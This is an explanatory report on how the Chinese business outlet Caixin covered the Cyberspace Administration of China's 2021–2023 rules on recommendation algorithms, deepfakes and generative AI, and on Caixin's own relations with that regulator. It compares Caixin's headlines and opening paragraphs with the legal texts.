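# Caixin's reporting on Chinese AI regulation, 2021 to 2023

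## What is Caixin, and how did it stand towards the regulator it covered?

Caixin is a Beijing-based business news group. It publishes in Chinese, chiefly on its website and in the magazine Caixin Weekly, and in English through Caixin Global. Between 2021 and 2023, China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued three sets of rules on artificial intelligence. The first covered the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see online, the second covered deepfakes and other synthetic media, and the third covered generative AI services such as chatbots. Caixin reported on all three. It also had a stake in the agency's decisions, because the CAC sets the list of news outlets that other Chinese websites may republish, and in October 2021 it left Caixin off that list.

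### Founding, owners and reputation

The journalist Hu Shuli set up Caixin in December 2009 after leaving *Caijing*, a business magazine she had co-founded in 1998, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent buys 20pc stakein Caixin*. Many of *Caijing*'s reporters and editors went with her. The new group made its name with investigations into corruption and pollution, and it drew a wide readership when COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, told the trade publication Press Gazette that Caixin was the best Chinese-language source on business and economics (Turvill, 2022, *Ranked*). He also joked that he would pay a lot to read the stories its reporters had written but could not publish.

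Caixin has had large state-linked shareholders, so foreign reports that describe it as private are only roughly right. Its first large backer, the state-owned newspaper company Zhejiang Daily Press Group, paid 40 million yuan for a 40% stake, according to Shine's *Tencent acquires stake in Caixin*. In late 2013 China Media Capital, a government-backed investment fund, bought into the group. The fund took over Zhejiang Daily's 40% and became the largest shareholder, according to people close to the deal cited in the South China Morning Post's *New boss, and backing, for Hu Shuli’s Caixin Media group*. The fund's chairman, Li Ruigang, became chairman of Caixin while also running a state-owned Shanghai media conglomerate. Around the same time, Caixin was moving its publications' licences from Zhejiang to Shanghai, where the fund had its operations, according to a newspaper report cited by China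 Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press.

A more relevant shareholder for coverage of AI is Tencent, the internet company behind WeChat, which bought a stake in 2012 that mainland media put at just under a fifth. Caixin said then that Tencent would stay out of daily operations and that its reporting would remain independent. Tencent was still a backer in 2019, when Zhu (2019) reported for Reuters that Caixin was seeking up to $200 million in new funding. Caixin therefore had a part-owner of the kind that the CAC's AI rules would bind. Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, also held shares until October 2021, when it sold them all, according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper. None of these reports offers evidence that either company influenced what Caixin wrote about AI regulation.

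Caixin says that a "public confidence committee" of academics, independent of its board and management, has the final say on editorial principles and can appoint or dismiss the editor-in-chief. The economist Wu Jinglian chairs it. The committee might protect the newsroom from Caixin's shareholders, but it has no power over the state, which can delete articles.

### The paywall and its readers

In October 2017 Caixin's Chinese site began charging for some of its exclusive articles, with plans from 498 yuan (then about $75) a year. Caixin (2017) described this as a first for a major Chinese news outlet, and quoted academics who doubted that readers would pay when free copies were so common. Caixin had already sued portals such as Sina and Sohu over its copyright. Li Xin, Caixin Global's managing director, later said in an interview with Telum Media (*Telum Talks To... Li Xin*) that Caixin needed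 another source of income because advertising was in a decline that looked irreversible.

Caixin's paying subscribers rose from 300,000 in 2019 to 510,000 in 2020. Caixin (2021) announced 700,000 in December 2021, by which time it described all of its online news as behind the paywall. The industry body FIPP put the figure at about 850,000 in June 2022, Caixin (2023) reported more than a million a year later, and the latest figure, from Caixin (2026), is 1.2 million. These totals come from the company and an industry ranking rather than audited accounts, but Caixin's paying audience clearly grew throughout the years in which the CAC was writing its AI rules.

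Caixin describes the readers of its Chinese weekly as leaders in politics, finance, industry and academia. Although this is marketing language, it gives a fair idea of who the editors are writing for. Such readers would want to know what a new regulation means for a company or an investment.

### Caixin Global and the formats

Caixin had put some stories into English since 2010, and in January 2017 it launched a much larger English platform at Davos. Caixin (2017) announced that the platform was for political, financial, business and academic circles. According to a Caixin sales brochure, its overseas readers come mainly from academic institutions that study China and companies interested in investing there.

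Li Xin told Telum Media that Caixin's Chinese service produces far more material, including news, analysis, opinion, blogs and databases, while the English service picks out stories relevant to non-Chinese readers and adds explanation. Many English articles are translations or adaptations of Chinese ones, according to Caixin's current *Editorial Policy*. So an English article usually gives some indication of what Chinese subscribers read, but an editor writing for foreigners may have chosen its emphasis. Even if there is no English article on some point, the Chinese edition may have covered it at length.

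Several labels recur in the coverage:

- A plain news report covers a single event, such as the publication of a draft rule.
- "Cover Story" and "In Depth" mark longer pieces, which set an event in the context of a company or an industry.
- "Special Report" (特别报道) is a standing section of the Chinese weekly. A recent example, Caixin's *最新特别报道｜影视剧变* (2026), deals with the upheaval in China's film and television industry.
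- CX Daily is a morning newsletter in English that strings together the openings of other articles. The edition headed *Ant Group Rebuilds for Regulators, but at What Cost?* (2022) gave two paragraphs of an In Depth piece before passing to foreign affairs, and *Chinese Internet Giants, AI Startups Rush to Jump on ChatGPT Bandwagon* (2023) carried the first paragraph of a Cover Story.
- Tech Insider, also in English, describes itself as a "twice-weekly wrap" of China's technology business.

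The labels matter when comparing coverage because a newsletter item may only point readers to a longer article, and including both would count the same reporting twice.

The paywall also limits what anyone without a subscription can check. On most Caixin pages, only the headline, date, label and opening paragraph are open. Caixin's *China's New Generative AI Rules, Xiaomi's Chip Design Dreams* (2023), a Tech Insider edition, is typical. Its open text on the final generative AI rules is a headline and one sentence, which sets the new guidelines beside the tech giants' "fevered pursuit" of the technology. Partner outlets carried a few articles in full, and digests by other organisations summarise some more. Since headlines and opening paragraphs contain most of a news report's framing, this evidence is good for establishing what Caixin put first, but it is poor for establishing what Caixin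 left out. A criticism missing from the opening may well appear later in the article, and a search can miss articles that exist.

### The regulator and its three sets of rules

China created the CAC in 2014 to bring control of the internet under one agency. Its central task is policing online content, and it came to lead on AI because the first AI systems to worry the Communist Party were the ones that spread or fabricated information. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the usual procedure. The CAC gets an issue onto the party leadership's agenda and writes the draft, often with help from scholars attached to other ministries. It then brings in those ministries to co-sign the final text.

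The three sets of rules came in quick succession:

- The **algorithm provisions**, on recommendation algorithms, appeared in draft on 27 August 2021, bear the date 31 December 2021, came out on 4 January 2022 and took effect on 1 March 2022.
- The **deep synthesis provisions**, on AI-generated or AI-altered media including deepfakes, appeared in draft on 28 January 2022, came out in final form on 11 December 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023.
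- The **interim measures**, on generative AI services, appeared in draft on 11 April 2023, came out in final form on 13 July 2023 and took effect on 15 August 2023.

All of them impose two duties. One is the *algorithm filing*, an entry that a provider must make in an online register that the CAC set up under the algorithm provisions. It is required for algorithms with what the rules call "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could sway what people think or move them to act together. The provider reports how it trained the algorithm, on which datasets, and how it uses it. Once the filing succeeds, a shortened version becomes public. Each algorithm needs its own filing, so Sheehan found that some firms had to make more than five for a single app.

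Some providers must complete a *security assessment*, which is a review of their service's risks. Sheehan describes a form of it in which the provider carries out the review itself and submits an "algorithm security self-assessment report" with its filing. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "security" and "safety", so English-language articles that mention a "safety assessment" may be describing the same duty.

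### Clashes in 2016

In March 2016 the CAC deleted an interview from Caixin's Chinese site in which Jiang Hong, a member of a national advisory body, argued that advisers should be free to speak their minds to the Communist Party's leaders. Caixin's English site then reported the deletion and called the CAC "a government censorship organ". It is very unusual for a Chinese outlet to reveal that it has been censored, as Forsythe noted in *Chinese Publication, Censored by Government, Exposes Article’s Removal* (*The New York Times*, 2016). The English service could evidently go further than the Chinese one, but its article had also vanished by the following evening, according to the BBC's *China magazine Caixin defiant on censorship of article* (2016).

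In 2005, while still at *Caijing*, Hu Shuli told the same newspaper that her journalists would go up to the line and perhaps push it, "but we never cross it".

That October the CAC ordered websites to stop reposting Caixin's articles for two months, citing repeated breaches of news and propaganda discipline. China Media Project reported at the time that the likely trigger was Caixin's coverage of lawyers who opposed new controls on law firms. One of the articles, about 168 lawyers petitioning for the controls to be repealed, had already disappeared from the site. The order could hurt Caixin financially because republication fees were an important part of its income. Commercial portals such as Sina and Sohu republish other outlets' articles because they are not allowed to do original reporting on current affairs.

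### The approved-source list of October 2021

On 20 October 2021 the CAC published a new version of its list of outlets whose news Chinese websites may republish. Sites that republish current-affairs stories from other outlets risk punishment. China Media Project (2021) compared the list's Beijing entries with those in the previous version, from 2016, and found that Caixin's website had been dropped. The omission stands out because the list had grown almost fourfold, to more than 1,350 sources, largely by adding the social media accounts of official outlets. *China boots Caixin financial news from approved media list* (2021), an Associated Press story in the Macau Daily Times, reports that *The Economic Observer*, another independent-minded paper, was dropped too.

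The CAC said it had removed outlets that no longer qualified, performed poorly or lacked influence, but it did not say why it had removed Caixin. Lack of influence is a hard reason to apply to a publication with 700,000 paying subscribers. The following month a senior CAC official, Xie Dengke, told a press briefing that the update was meant to correct the "chaotic dissemination" of news, and mentioned data-security problems as possible grounds for removal. He did not comment on Caixin, according to the Inquirer's *China says update of news-sources list meant to fix ‘chaotic dissemination’* (2021). Caixin gave the Associated Press no comment.

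News reports offered two explanations for Caixin's removal from the list, neither related to AI. The full headline of Bloomberg's *China Removes Caixin From List of Official News Outlets* (2021) said the removal came after Caixin had "angered officials", and the article mentioned Caixin's record of critical reporting and the "censorship organ" episode. This is plausible, but the article identifies no particular story that provoked the decision. Radio Free Asia's *China drops Caixin from list of news sources pre-approved to syndicate content* suggested a different cause, a draft rule from earlier that month that would bar private capital from the news business. The timing fits, but Caixin's ownership fits less well, since a government-backed fund reportedly held a 40% stake.

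How much the removal hurt Caixin is also debatable. Bloomberg stressed that Caixin's articles could no longer appear on portals where much of the Chinese public reads news. China Media Project thought this might overstate the matter, since Caixin already kept much of its work behind a paywall and forbade reposting without permission. After the removal, websites could not run a Caixin story even with Caixin's consent. Subscriptions rose steadily afterwards, which supports the more cautious reading for Caixin's core audience, but they don't measure the loss of casual readers who used to come across its stories on Sina. The CAC revised the list again in August 2025, and China Media Project's account of that revision (2025) records Caixin's removal in 2021 and mentions no return.

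No source shows that Caixin's removal from the list, which came between the draft of the algorithm provisions and their final text, changed its coverage of AI. The list governs republication, and China Media Project pointed out that it has little to do with the limits Caixin faces when reporting a story. AI regulation was also a comparatively safe subject. Sheehan, writing in July 2023, found public debate on it in China "unusually lively and open", partly because the questions were technical and new, and ministries and state companies did not yet have entrenched interests to defend.

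## How did Caixin report the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes?

In its English articles, Caixin introduced the algorithm provisions as part of a campaign against the power of internet companies, and the deep synthesis provisions as a requirement to get people's permission before altering their faces or voices. Both descriptions have a basis in the rules. However, Caixin's claim that regulators were taking away a "cornerstone" of the big platforms' business models goes well beyond what the algorithm provisions require, and its opening on deepfakes does not mention that the deep synthesis provisions also cover chatbots.

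### A campaign against big tech

Caixin was covering complaints about algorithms a year before the rules came out. In January 2021 the China Consumers Association, a government-backed group, accused tech companies of using algorithms to "bully" consumers and called for regulators to have stronger powers. Caixin's *Pushback Against China Tech Giants Grows With Accusation of Algorithmic ‘Bullying’* (2021), an edition of the CX Daily newsletter, called algorithm-based advertising and sales "a new front" in the country's push to control big tech. It also reported that the market regulator would continue its antitrust drive against data monopolies.

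On 17 August 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces China's competition law, published draft rules that would stop companies from using data or algorithms to influence users' choices or hijack other companies' web traffic. Caixin's report on the draft, *China's Regulators Target Unfair Competition With New Rules* (Cheng, 2021), also described the record $2.8 billion fine that Alibaba had received in April, partly for forcing merchants to use only one platform. It mentioned fines on seven companies for deals made without advance clearance, and an order to Tencent and 13 other developers to fix "harassing" pop-up windows. Caixin had therefore already covered algorithms as a competition problem when the CAC published its own draft ten days later.

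The CAC took comments on that draft until 26 September, according to *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2021), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Searches found no Caixin report on the draft, though one may well exist, since Caixin later called the regulations "closely watched". Nine government bodies, including the CAC, also announced a three-year campaign to build a system for supervising algorithms. Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the campaign in *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021).

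When the final text appeared on 4 January 2022, Caixin's *New Algorithm Rules, Xiaomi’s Run at Apple* (2022), a Tech Insider edition, called algorithms the "latest front" in Beijing's efforts to tame its internet sector, almost the same phrase Caixin had used a year earlier. A longer article, Caixin's *China Tightens Grip on Big Tech’s Use of Algorithms* (2022), followed the next morning. Only its first two paragraphs are free on its own page, but a CX Daily edition, Caixin's *What China’s New Cybersecurity Review Regime Means for IPOs* (2022), reprinted those and a third. In the third paragraph, Caixin wrote that the rules were part of a campaign to rein in the internet sector's "mushrooming power", that they largely followed the draft, and that four agencies had drawn them up.

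The newsletter led with tougher security reviews for data-rich companies that want to list abroad. The CAC had announced the reviews on the same day as the algorithm provisions. The listing rules were probably more urgent news for readers who had invested in Chinese technology companies.

### How well the campaign framing fits

The final provisions support Caixin's framing better than the draft did. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a full translation with a list of changes, shows that the market regulator joined the CAC as one of the issuing agencies. A new Article 15 bars providers from using algorithms to restrict other companies unreasonably or to behave monopolistically.

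But Article 15 is the only one of the 35 articles devoted to competition between companies. Many of the others concern what people see. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a stock official phrase for uplifting content that suits the party. Article 11 requires them to show content of this kind prominently on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Other articles protect particular groups:

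- Providers may not use recommendations to lead minors into online addiction.
- They must help elderly users avoid fraud.
- Platforms that assign work by algorithm, such as food delivery apps, must protect workers' pay and rest.
- Sellers may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices.

Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, later estimated that half of the rules dealt with consumer rights and half with tighter control of online content. Her estimate appears in *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms* (McGregor, 2022), an article in the business magazine Fortune. By her estimate, little of the text dealt with curbing the companies' market power, even if that aim was politically important.

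The subscriber-only part of Caixin's article took a broader view. A digest of the article by the business publication China Economic Review includes a quotation from Schaefer that is missing from the free paragraphs. She said the rules "reflect some of the biggest concerns across Chinese society today", such as content control, the ageing population, the transparency of big tech companies and anti-competitive behaviour. This summarises the provisions more accurately than the headline or the opening. Chinese-language searches turn up no corresponding report on Caixin's Chinese site, so it is unclear whether Chinese subscribers got the same emphasis.

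Caixin was right that the final rules largely followed the draft, but one change weakened protection for users. The draft had banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", and DigiChina notes that the final version dropped those words.

### Did regulators take away a "cornerstone"?

Caixin reported in January that, from 1 March, consumers would be able to switch recommendations off, and to see or delete the keywords that algorithms used to target them. Taken literally, the article's opening paragraph described a much stricter measure, a ban on recommendation algorithms. It said regulators were "taking away a cornerstone" of the business models of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and defined that cornerstone as the use of algorithms to determine what people read, watch and buy online.

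The second paragraph is much closer to the law. Article 17 of the provisions, in DigiChina's translation, requires a provider to offer users either a choice "to not target their individual characteristics" or a convenient way to switch the recommendation service off. If a user switches it off, the provider must stop it immediately, but it can leave recommendations on for users who take no action.

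The word "or" in Article 17 also gives companies a choice. A shopping app could comply by offering a version that ignores the user's history but still uses an algorithm to rank products, for example by total sales. So even the phrase "the right to switch off algorithmic recommendations" is slightly too strong.

Caixin's "keywords" are what the provisions call user tags, the labels a company attaches to someone to predict their interests. A tag might mark a person as keen on fashion or as having money to spend. Users must be able to "choose or delete" the tags behind personalised recommendations. Caixin wrote "see or delete", a reasonable paraphrase because people can hardly choose among tags they can't see.

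The penalties were also small for companies of this size. If a company breaks Article 17 and no other law sets a penalty, officials first issue a warning and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to about $16,000). Alibaba's antitrust fine was more than 170,000 times that maximum. In such cases officials must also suspend "information updates", which is a greater threat because it could do real damage to a news or video app.

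Caixin's "cornerstone" claim was wrong as a description of the rules but defensible as a forecast of how regulators might use them. Article 8 prohibits algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and a strict regulator could apply that to almost any feed designed to hold people's attention. In January 2022, after a year of record fines, investors had good reason to expect strictness. The China Economic Review digest improved on Caixin's wording by saying that the rules would "limit" the use of algorithms, though it still called them a major blow to the tech giants.

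### What happened to recommendations afterwards

By mid-March 2022, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), Baidu, Taobao and WeChat all let users turn recommendations off, according to TechNode's *Recommendation algorithms for Chinese apps can now be turned off* (2022). Some apps also began to list the personal information they collected, to try to persuade users to leave the algorithms on.

The switch for turning off recommendations was often hard to find. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary that the US think tank translated, is broadly enthusiastic about the rules, but its author, an IT professional, needed a fair amount of time to find the switches in several major apps. The author argued that a function most users can't find might as well not exist, and suggested requiring apps to get express permission before personalising anything, as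 under the European Union's data protection law. That would have restricted personalisation much more, because companies could not have personalised content for users who ignored the request. Li (2022), in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, also complained in the state-run China Daily that most app operators hid the button deep in their settings.

In April the CAC began an inspection campaign, which Caixin covered by running a Bloomberg story, *China Targets Big Tech’s Algorithms in Persistent Crackdown* (2022). The CAC planned to visit companies and have them submit their services for review, concentrating on large and influential platforms. Bloomberg described a campaign to "rein in" internet giants, language that matched Caixin's own in January.

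In August 2022 the CAC published details of 30 algorithms, including ones from Alibaba, ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan. Publication was already part of the algorithm filing procedure. Under Article 24, a provider must file within ten working days of starting a service and include the text it proposes to make public. Article 25 gives officials 30 working days to accept a complete filing and publish it. McGregor nevertheless called the release an unprecedented step and an escalation of the campaign against big tech. Schaefer knew of no other country with such a list. The published entries contained no computer code, and Schaefer said it was unclear how much code the CAC would ever see.

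Three years after Caixin's article, platforms still used recommendation algorithms and regulators were still trying to control them. In November 2024 the CAC announced another campaign, this time against "information cocoons", in which people see only what already interests them. Semafor's *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* reported that the use of algorithms in e-commerce and other services had soared. The following May the CAC said the campaign had achieved some results but that problems remained, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025).

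Caixin's January 2025 cover story, *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025), described a new wave of regulation meant to set rules, make algorithms more transparent and balance power among suppliers, users and platforms. It said earlier rounds had focused on platform expansion and monopolistic behaviour. This contrast is overstated, because the 2022 provisions had already required companies to publish the basic principles and purposes of their algorithms, and had covered unfair pricing and the treatment of delivery workers. Caixin had reported those provisions as part of the earlier campaign, which may be why it presented transparency as new in 2025.

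### Deepfakes and consent

The Cyberspace Administration of China published its *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) on the evening of Sunday 11 December 2022, according to the document's time stamp. Two days later Caixin published *China to Set Rules for Creating 'Deepfakes'* (2022). Its two free paragraphs describe one requirement, that platforms that let users realistically change how people look and sound in videos must tell those users to get advance permission from the people concerned. Caixin then named the three agencies responsible and gave the starting date, 10 January.

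This accurately describes half of Article 14. The full text is in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an entry in a database of AI laws run from Georgetown University. Caixin carefully distinguished the platform's duty from the users'. Users must notify the people whose faces or voices they are editing and obtain their consent, and the platform must prompt users to do so. The provisions do not require the platform to check that those people have agreed.

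Consent is a small part of the 25 articles, though. The provisions also contain these duties, none of which appears in Caixin's opening:

- **Labels.** Providers must put a conspicuous label on several kinds of synthetic content that could mislead the public, including face swaps and imitated voices. Nobody may remove or hide the label.
- **Identity checks.** Users must prove who they are, for instance with a phone or identity card number, before they can publish anything through the service.
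- **Content control.** Providers must keep to the "correct political direction", review what users put in and what comes out, and act against rumours. Neither they nor their users may produce or spread fake news.
- **Algorithm filing.** The filing duty in the algorithm provisions applies here too.
- **Security assessment.** Anyone who provides tools for generating or editing faces or voices must carry one out, either alone or through a professional body. The same applies to tools for other content that might affect national security or the nation's image.
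- **App stores.** Stores must check whether a service has completed its assessment and filing, and must act against services that break the rules, for example by removing them.
- **Training data.** Providers must keep the data secure and follow privacy law where it includes personal information.

The subscriber-only part of the article may well cover much of this. As in January, though, Caixin put a protection for individuals near the top, and the political requirements were not in the free text. For a company running a face-swapping app, the filing and the security assessment would probably be more work than a consent notice, so even business readers would have needed the rest of the article.

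Caixin's use of the word "deepfakes" also made the rules look narrower than they were, and readers of its headline and opening would not have known that the rules covered chatbots. Article 23 defines deep synthesis to include technologies for generating text and holding question-and-answer dialogues, and Article 17 requires labels on "smart dialogue" services that imitate a person and might mislead the public. The provisions, which came out less than two weeks after ChatGPT, gave China binding rules for chatbots before it began drafting its measures on generative AI.

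### Labels in 2025

Caixin first gave labels their own headline when a separate set of rules took effect on 1 September 2025. *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) opened by reporting that tech companies and social media platforms must clearly mark AI-generated material. It added that the rules require both explicit labels, which people can see, and hidden ones.

Caixin called these rules "long-anticipated", and much of what they required was already law. The deep synthesis provisions had required visible labels since January 2023, along with technical marks that do not interfere with using the content. Social media platforms had some responsibility even before that, because Article 9 of the algorithm provisions requires a recommendation service that discovers unlabelled synthetic content to label it before letting it spread further.

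By 2025 companies were putting this into practice in more detail. A summary on Caixin's page, marked as AI-generated, says that Douyin asks creators to declare their use of AI and runs its own detection tools in case they don't. It also says that Douyin introduced platform rules on AI labels in 2023, the year the deep synthesis provisions took effect.

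## How did Caixin report the rules on generative AI?

In 2023 Caixin covered generative AI mainly as a commercial race and presented the regulator's rules as events that could slow or help the competing companies. In April it accurately described the CAC's draft as tighter oversight. The free part of its July report on the final interim measures was less reliable, because it stated the main duty on companies almost as broadly as the draft had and did not mention that the government had softened much of the text.

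### The race to match ChatGPT

On 10 April 2023, the day before the CAC published its draft, Caixin ran a cover story about Chinese companies hurrying to build rivals to ChatGPT. It opened with Wang Huiwen, a billionaire co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, who had announced in February that he would invest $50 million of his own money in a Chinese version of ChatGPT. A month later his startup, Lightyear Technology, bought a machine learning company called Beijing OneFlow Technology. Caixin took this as a sign that an AI "gold rush" was "well and truly underway".

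Caixin Global carried two items on the draft the following evening. The first, Bloomberg's *China Plans to Mandate Reviews for ChatGPT-Like AI Services* (2023), reported that generative AI services would need a security review before they could operate. Bloomberg said this cast uncertainty over the chatbots that Baidu and other large companies had already unveiled. Caixin's *China Plans Tighter Oversight of ChatGPT-Like Services* (2023), an edition of its Tech Insider newsletter, came out 80 minutes later. Its headline began with the draft, but its first item was about tech companies entering the chatbot business and their problems with chips.

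"Tighter oversight" was a fair summary. The deep synthesis provisions already covered chatbots, but the draft went much further. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated in full by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before offering a service to the public (Article 6). It also required generated content to be "true and accurate" (Article 4), which no company could guarantee because language models produce plausible text that is sometimes false. If a model produced content that broke the rules, the provider had three months to prevent a repeat by retraining the model or by similar means.

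In its free paragraphs, Bloomberg listed the requirements on accuracy, intellectual property, discrimination, security and labelling, but did not mention the first requirement in Article 4, that content reflect the "Socialist Core Values" and contain nothing that subverts state power.

### The special report in May

The following month Caixin Global published a special report in several parts. The introduction, *China's AI Charge* (2023), described the "new round of enthusiasm" for AI that ChatGPT had set off in China, and named Alibaba, Baidu, Iflytek and SenseTime among the companies planning rivals to ChatGPT. The fourth part, *China's AI Charge Part 4* (2023), was about balancing ethics and innovation.

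Caixin begins its account of the risks with Wang Yonggang, dean of the AI institute at the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures, who called ethical and social risks a major issue. It then lists fraud using AI-generated pictures, video and audio, and fake websites and apps that collect advertising clicks or manipulate search results and app store rankings. In each case, outsiders misuse the technology at the expense of consumers and advertisers. The free paragraphs do not mention political content, which worried the CAC most, or the draft rules the CAC had published a month earlier.

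Sinovation also had a commercial interest in the subject. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, once ran Google China, and the April Tech Insider had mentioned a former Google China chief among those joining the chatbot trend. An AI investor may understand the risks well but is unlikely to argue for strict rules on AI developers. The subscriber-only part may have quoted people who argued for them.

### The final rules as "guidelines"

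The CAC published the final text on Thursday 13 July. Caixin's *China Issues Final Guidelines for Managing Generative AI Services* (2023) is dated the next day, and its free part is two sentences long. In the first, Caixin reported that China had issued "finalized guidelines" while its tech giants continued to pursue the technology. In the second, it reported that providers "should carry out a security review" and must register their algorithms with the authorities, under rules from seven agencies.

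The interim measures are binding, so "guidelines" is the wrong word for them. The official Chinese text is an order in the names of the seven agencies' heads, and its title uses the word 办法 (*banfa*, "measures"), a common name for rules issued by Chinese government departments. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend its service. Guidelines come up only in Article 16, as something that agencies might write later to add detail. The government's English-language site, gov.cn, called the document a "regulation".

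This is a minor fault, since Caixin's second sentence said "rules", and Bloomberg had also called the draft "guidelines". But a reader who saw "guidelines" in the headline and "should" in the text could easily have mistaken the measures for official advice.

The sentence about the security review could have misled a company more seriously. Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment and algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion properties" or the power to mobilise people, the same limit as in the algorithm provisions. Caixin's opening left out this limit, which made the rules sound stricter than they were, as the opening of its "cornerstone" article had in January 2022. In both articles, the subscriber-only part may have supplied the missing details.

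Article 2 also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank that gives its staff a chatbot to draft documents, for instance, does not have to file anything under the measures. In a July 2023 note titled *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), the Chinese law firm Han Kun said this would ease the concerns of many companies that wanted to use generative AI internally. Caixin's business readers probably included people at many such companies.

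### What changed between the draft and the final text

The government rewrote much of the document in three months:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products, as well as public services | Services to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people; Article 17 does not say when |
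| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Prohibited output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
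| Users' identities | Providers must require real identity information | No such requirement |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases where no other law sets a penalty | No fine of its own |

The final text also promised support for the industry. Article 3 puts equal emphasis on development and security and calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision. Article 6 encourages companies to share computing power and proposes opening more public data for training. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a Japanese discussion paper on how China balanced regulation and innovation, describes the difference between the two texts as an abrupt change of direction.

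Some of the concessions were smaller than they looked. The Library of Congress notes in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* that the real-name requirement was removed, but the deep synthesis provisions still required users to prove who they were before publishing anything through such a service. The same summary says that a clause making providers responsible for the legality of their training data was also removed, but Article 7 still requires them to use data from lawful sources. Companies could also still face fines under China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws.

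The final text is stricter in a few places. Providers must report users' illegal activities to the authorities and restrict or cut off those users' service. A new Article 20 lets the CAC tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break Chinese law, which could mean blocking them.

Caixin mentioned none of these changes in the free text of its July report or in the sentence on the measures in that day's Tech Insider. When the algorithm provisions came out in January 2022, Caixin had told newsletter readers that the final rules largely followed the draft. Anyone who read only the openings of the April and July 2023 reports could have wrongly assumed that the final generative AI rules also largely followed their draft.

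It is unclear whether Caixin's Chinese readers learned more. Searches of its Chinese site for 生成式人工智能 ("generative AI") found no 2023 report on either text, although the Chinese edition is unlikely to have ignored them.

### "Floodgates" and a "green light"

By the autumn, Caixin was describing the government as helping the industry. Its In Depth article of 31 October, *The Opportunities and Roadblocks Facing China’s AI Models* (2023), began by saying that Beijing had "lifted the floodgates" for Chinese firms to launch AI services. It reported that China had released more large language models that year than the United States. Citing company announcements, it also said models from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were among the first to get the "green light".

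The first approvals had come two months earlier. On 31 August, the business news outlet Yicai reported that eight models could open to the public, including those of Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and the startups Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Alibaba was still waiting for a similar permit, and Yicai's report did not list Tencent. Caixin's "among the first" was accurate for Baidu but somewhat overstated for Alibaba and Tencent. The free paragraphs of Caixin's report do not mention that Tencent had invested in Caixin.

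"Floodgates" gives the wrong impression of the process, because each registered service had to go through the filing procedure. By Yicai's count, Chinese developers had already launched almost 80 models with more than a billion parameters, and the first batch was about a tenth of them. The total grew quickly afterwards. The CAC had registered 439 services by the end of June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), and 611 by 1 November, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025).

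### Is the filing a registration or a licence?

Caixin wrote of a "green light", and Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the CAC had "green-lit" a handful of firms. Both phrases imply that companies needed permission, which is not quite how the measures are worded. Article 17 uses the word 备案 (*bei'an*), which means filing something for the record. Article 23 deals separately with administrative permits, which a provider needs only where other laws require them. The algorithm provisions, to which Article 17 refers, allow companies to file *after* launching a service.

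Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about how registration worked in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

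The most detailed attempt to resolve the disagreement is by Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor, reviewed official documents and spoke to several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The interviews, from April to June 2024, revealed two procedures. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality. Generative AI products for the public then usually go through a second and much harder procedure, known informally as the large model filing:

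1. The company submits documents that include a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. It creates accounts through which the provincial internet regulator can test the model before launch.
3. If the CAC is dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

Officially, no model fails, but a company can be stuck in this cycle for a long time. The authorities have not published what they test, though all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to be central. The lawyers said the procedures kept changing, and they contradicted one another on some points, such as whether the provincial offices do the testing or only forward the documents. But many of Bit Wise's sources agreed on the main point in dispute, that the authorities test public-facing models directly.

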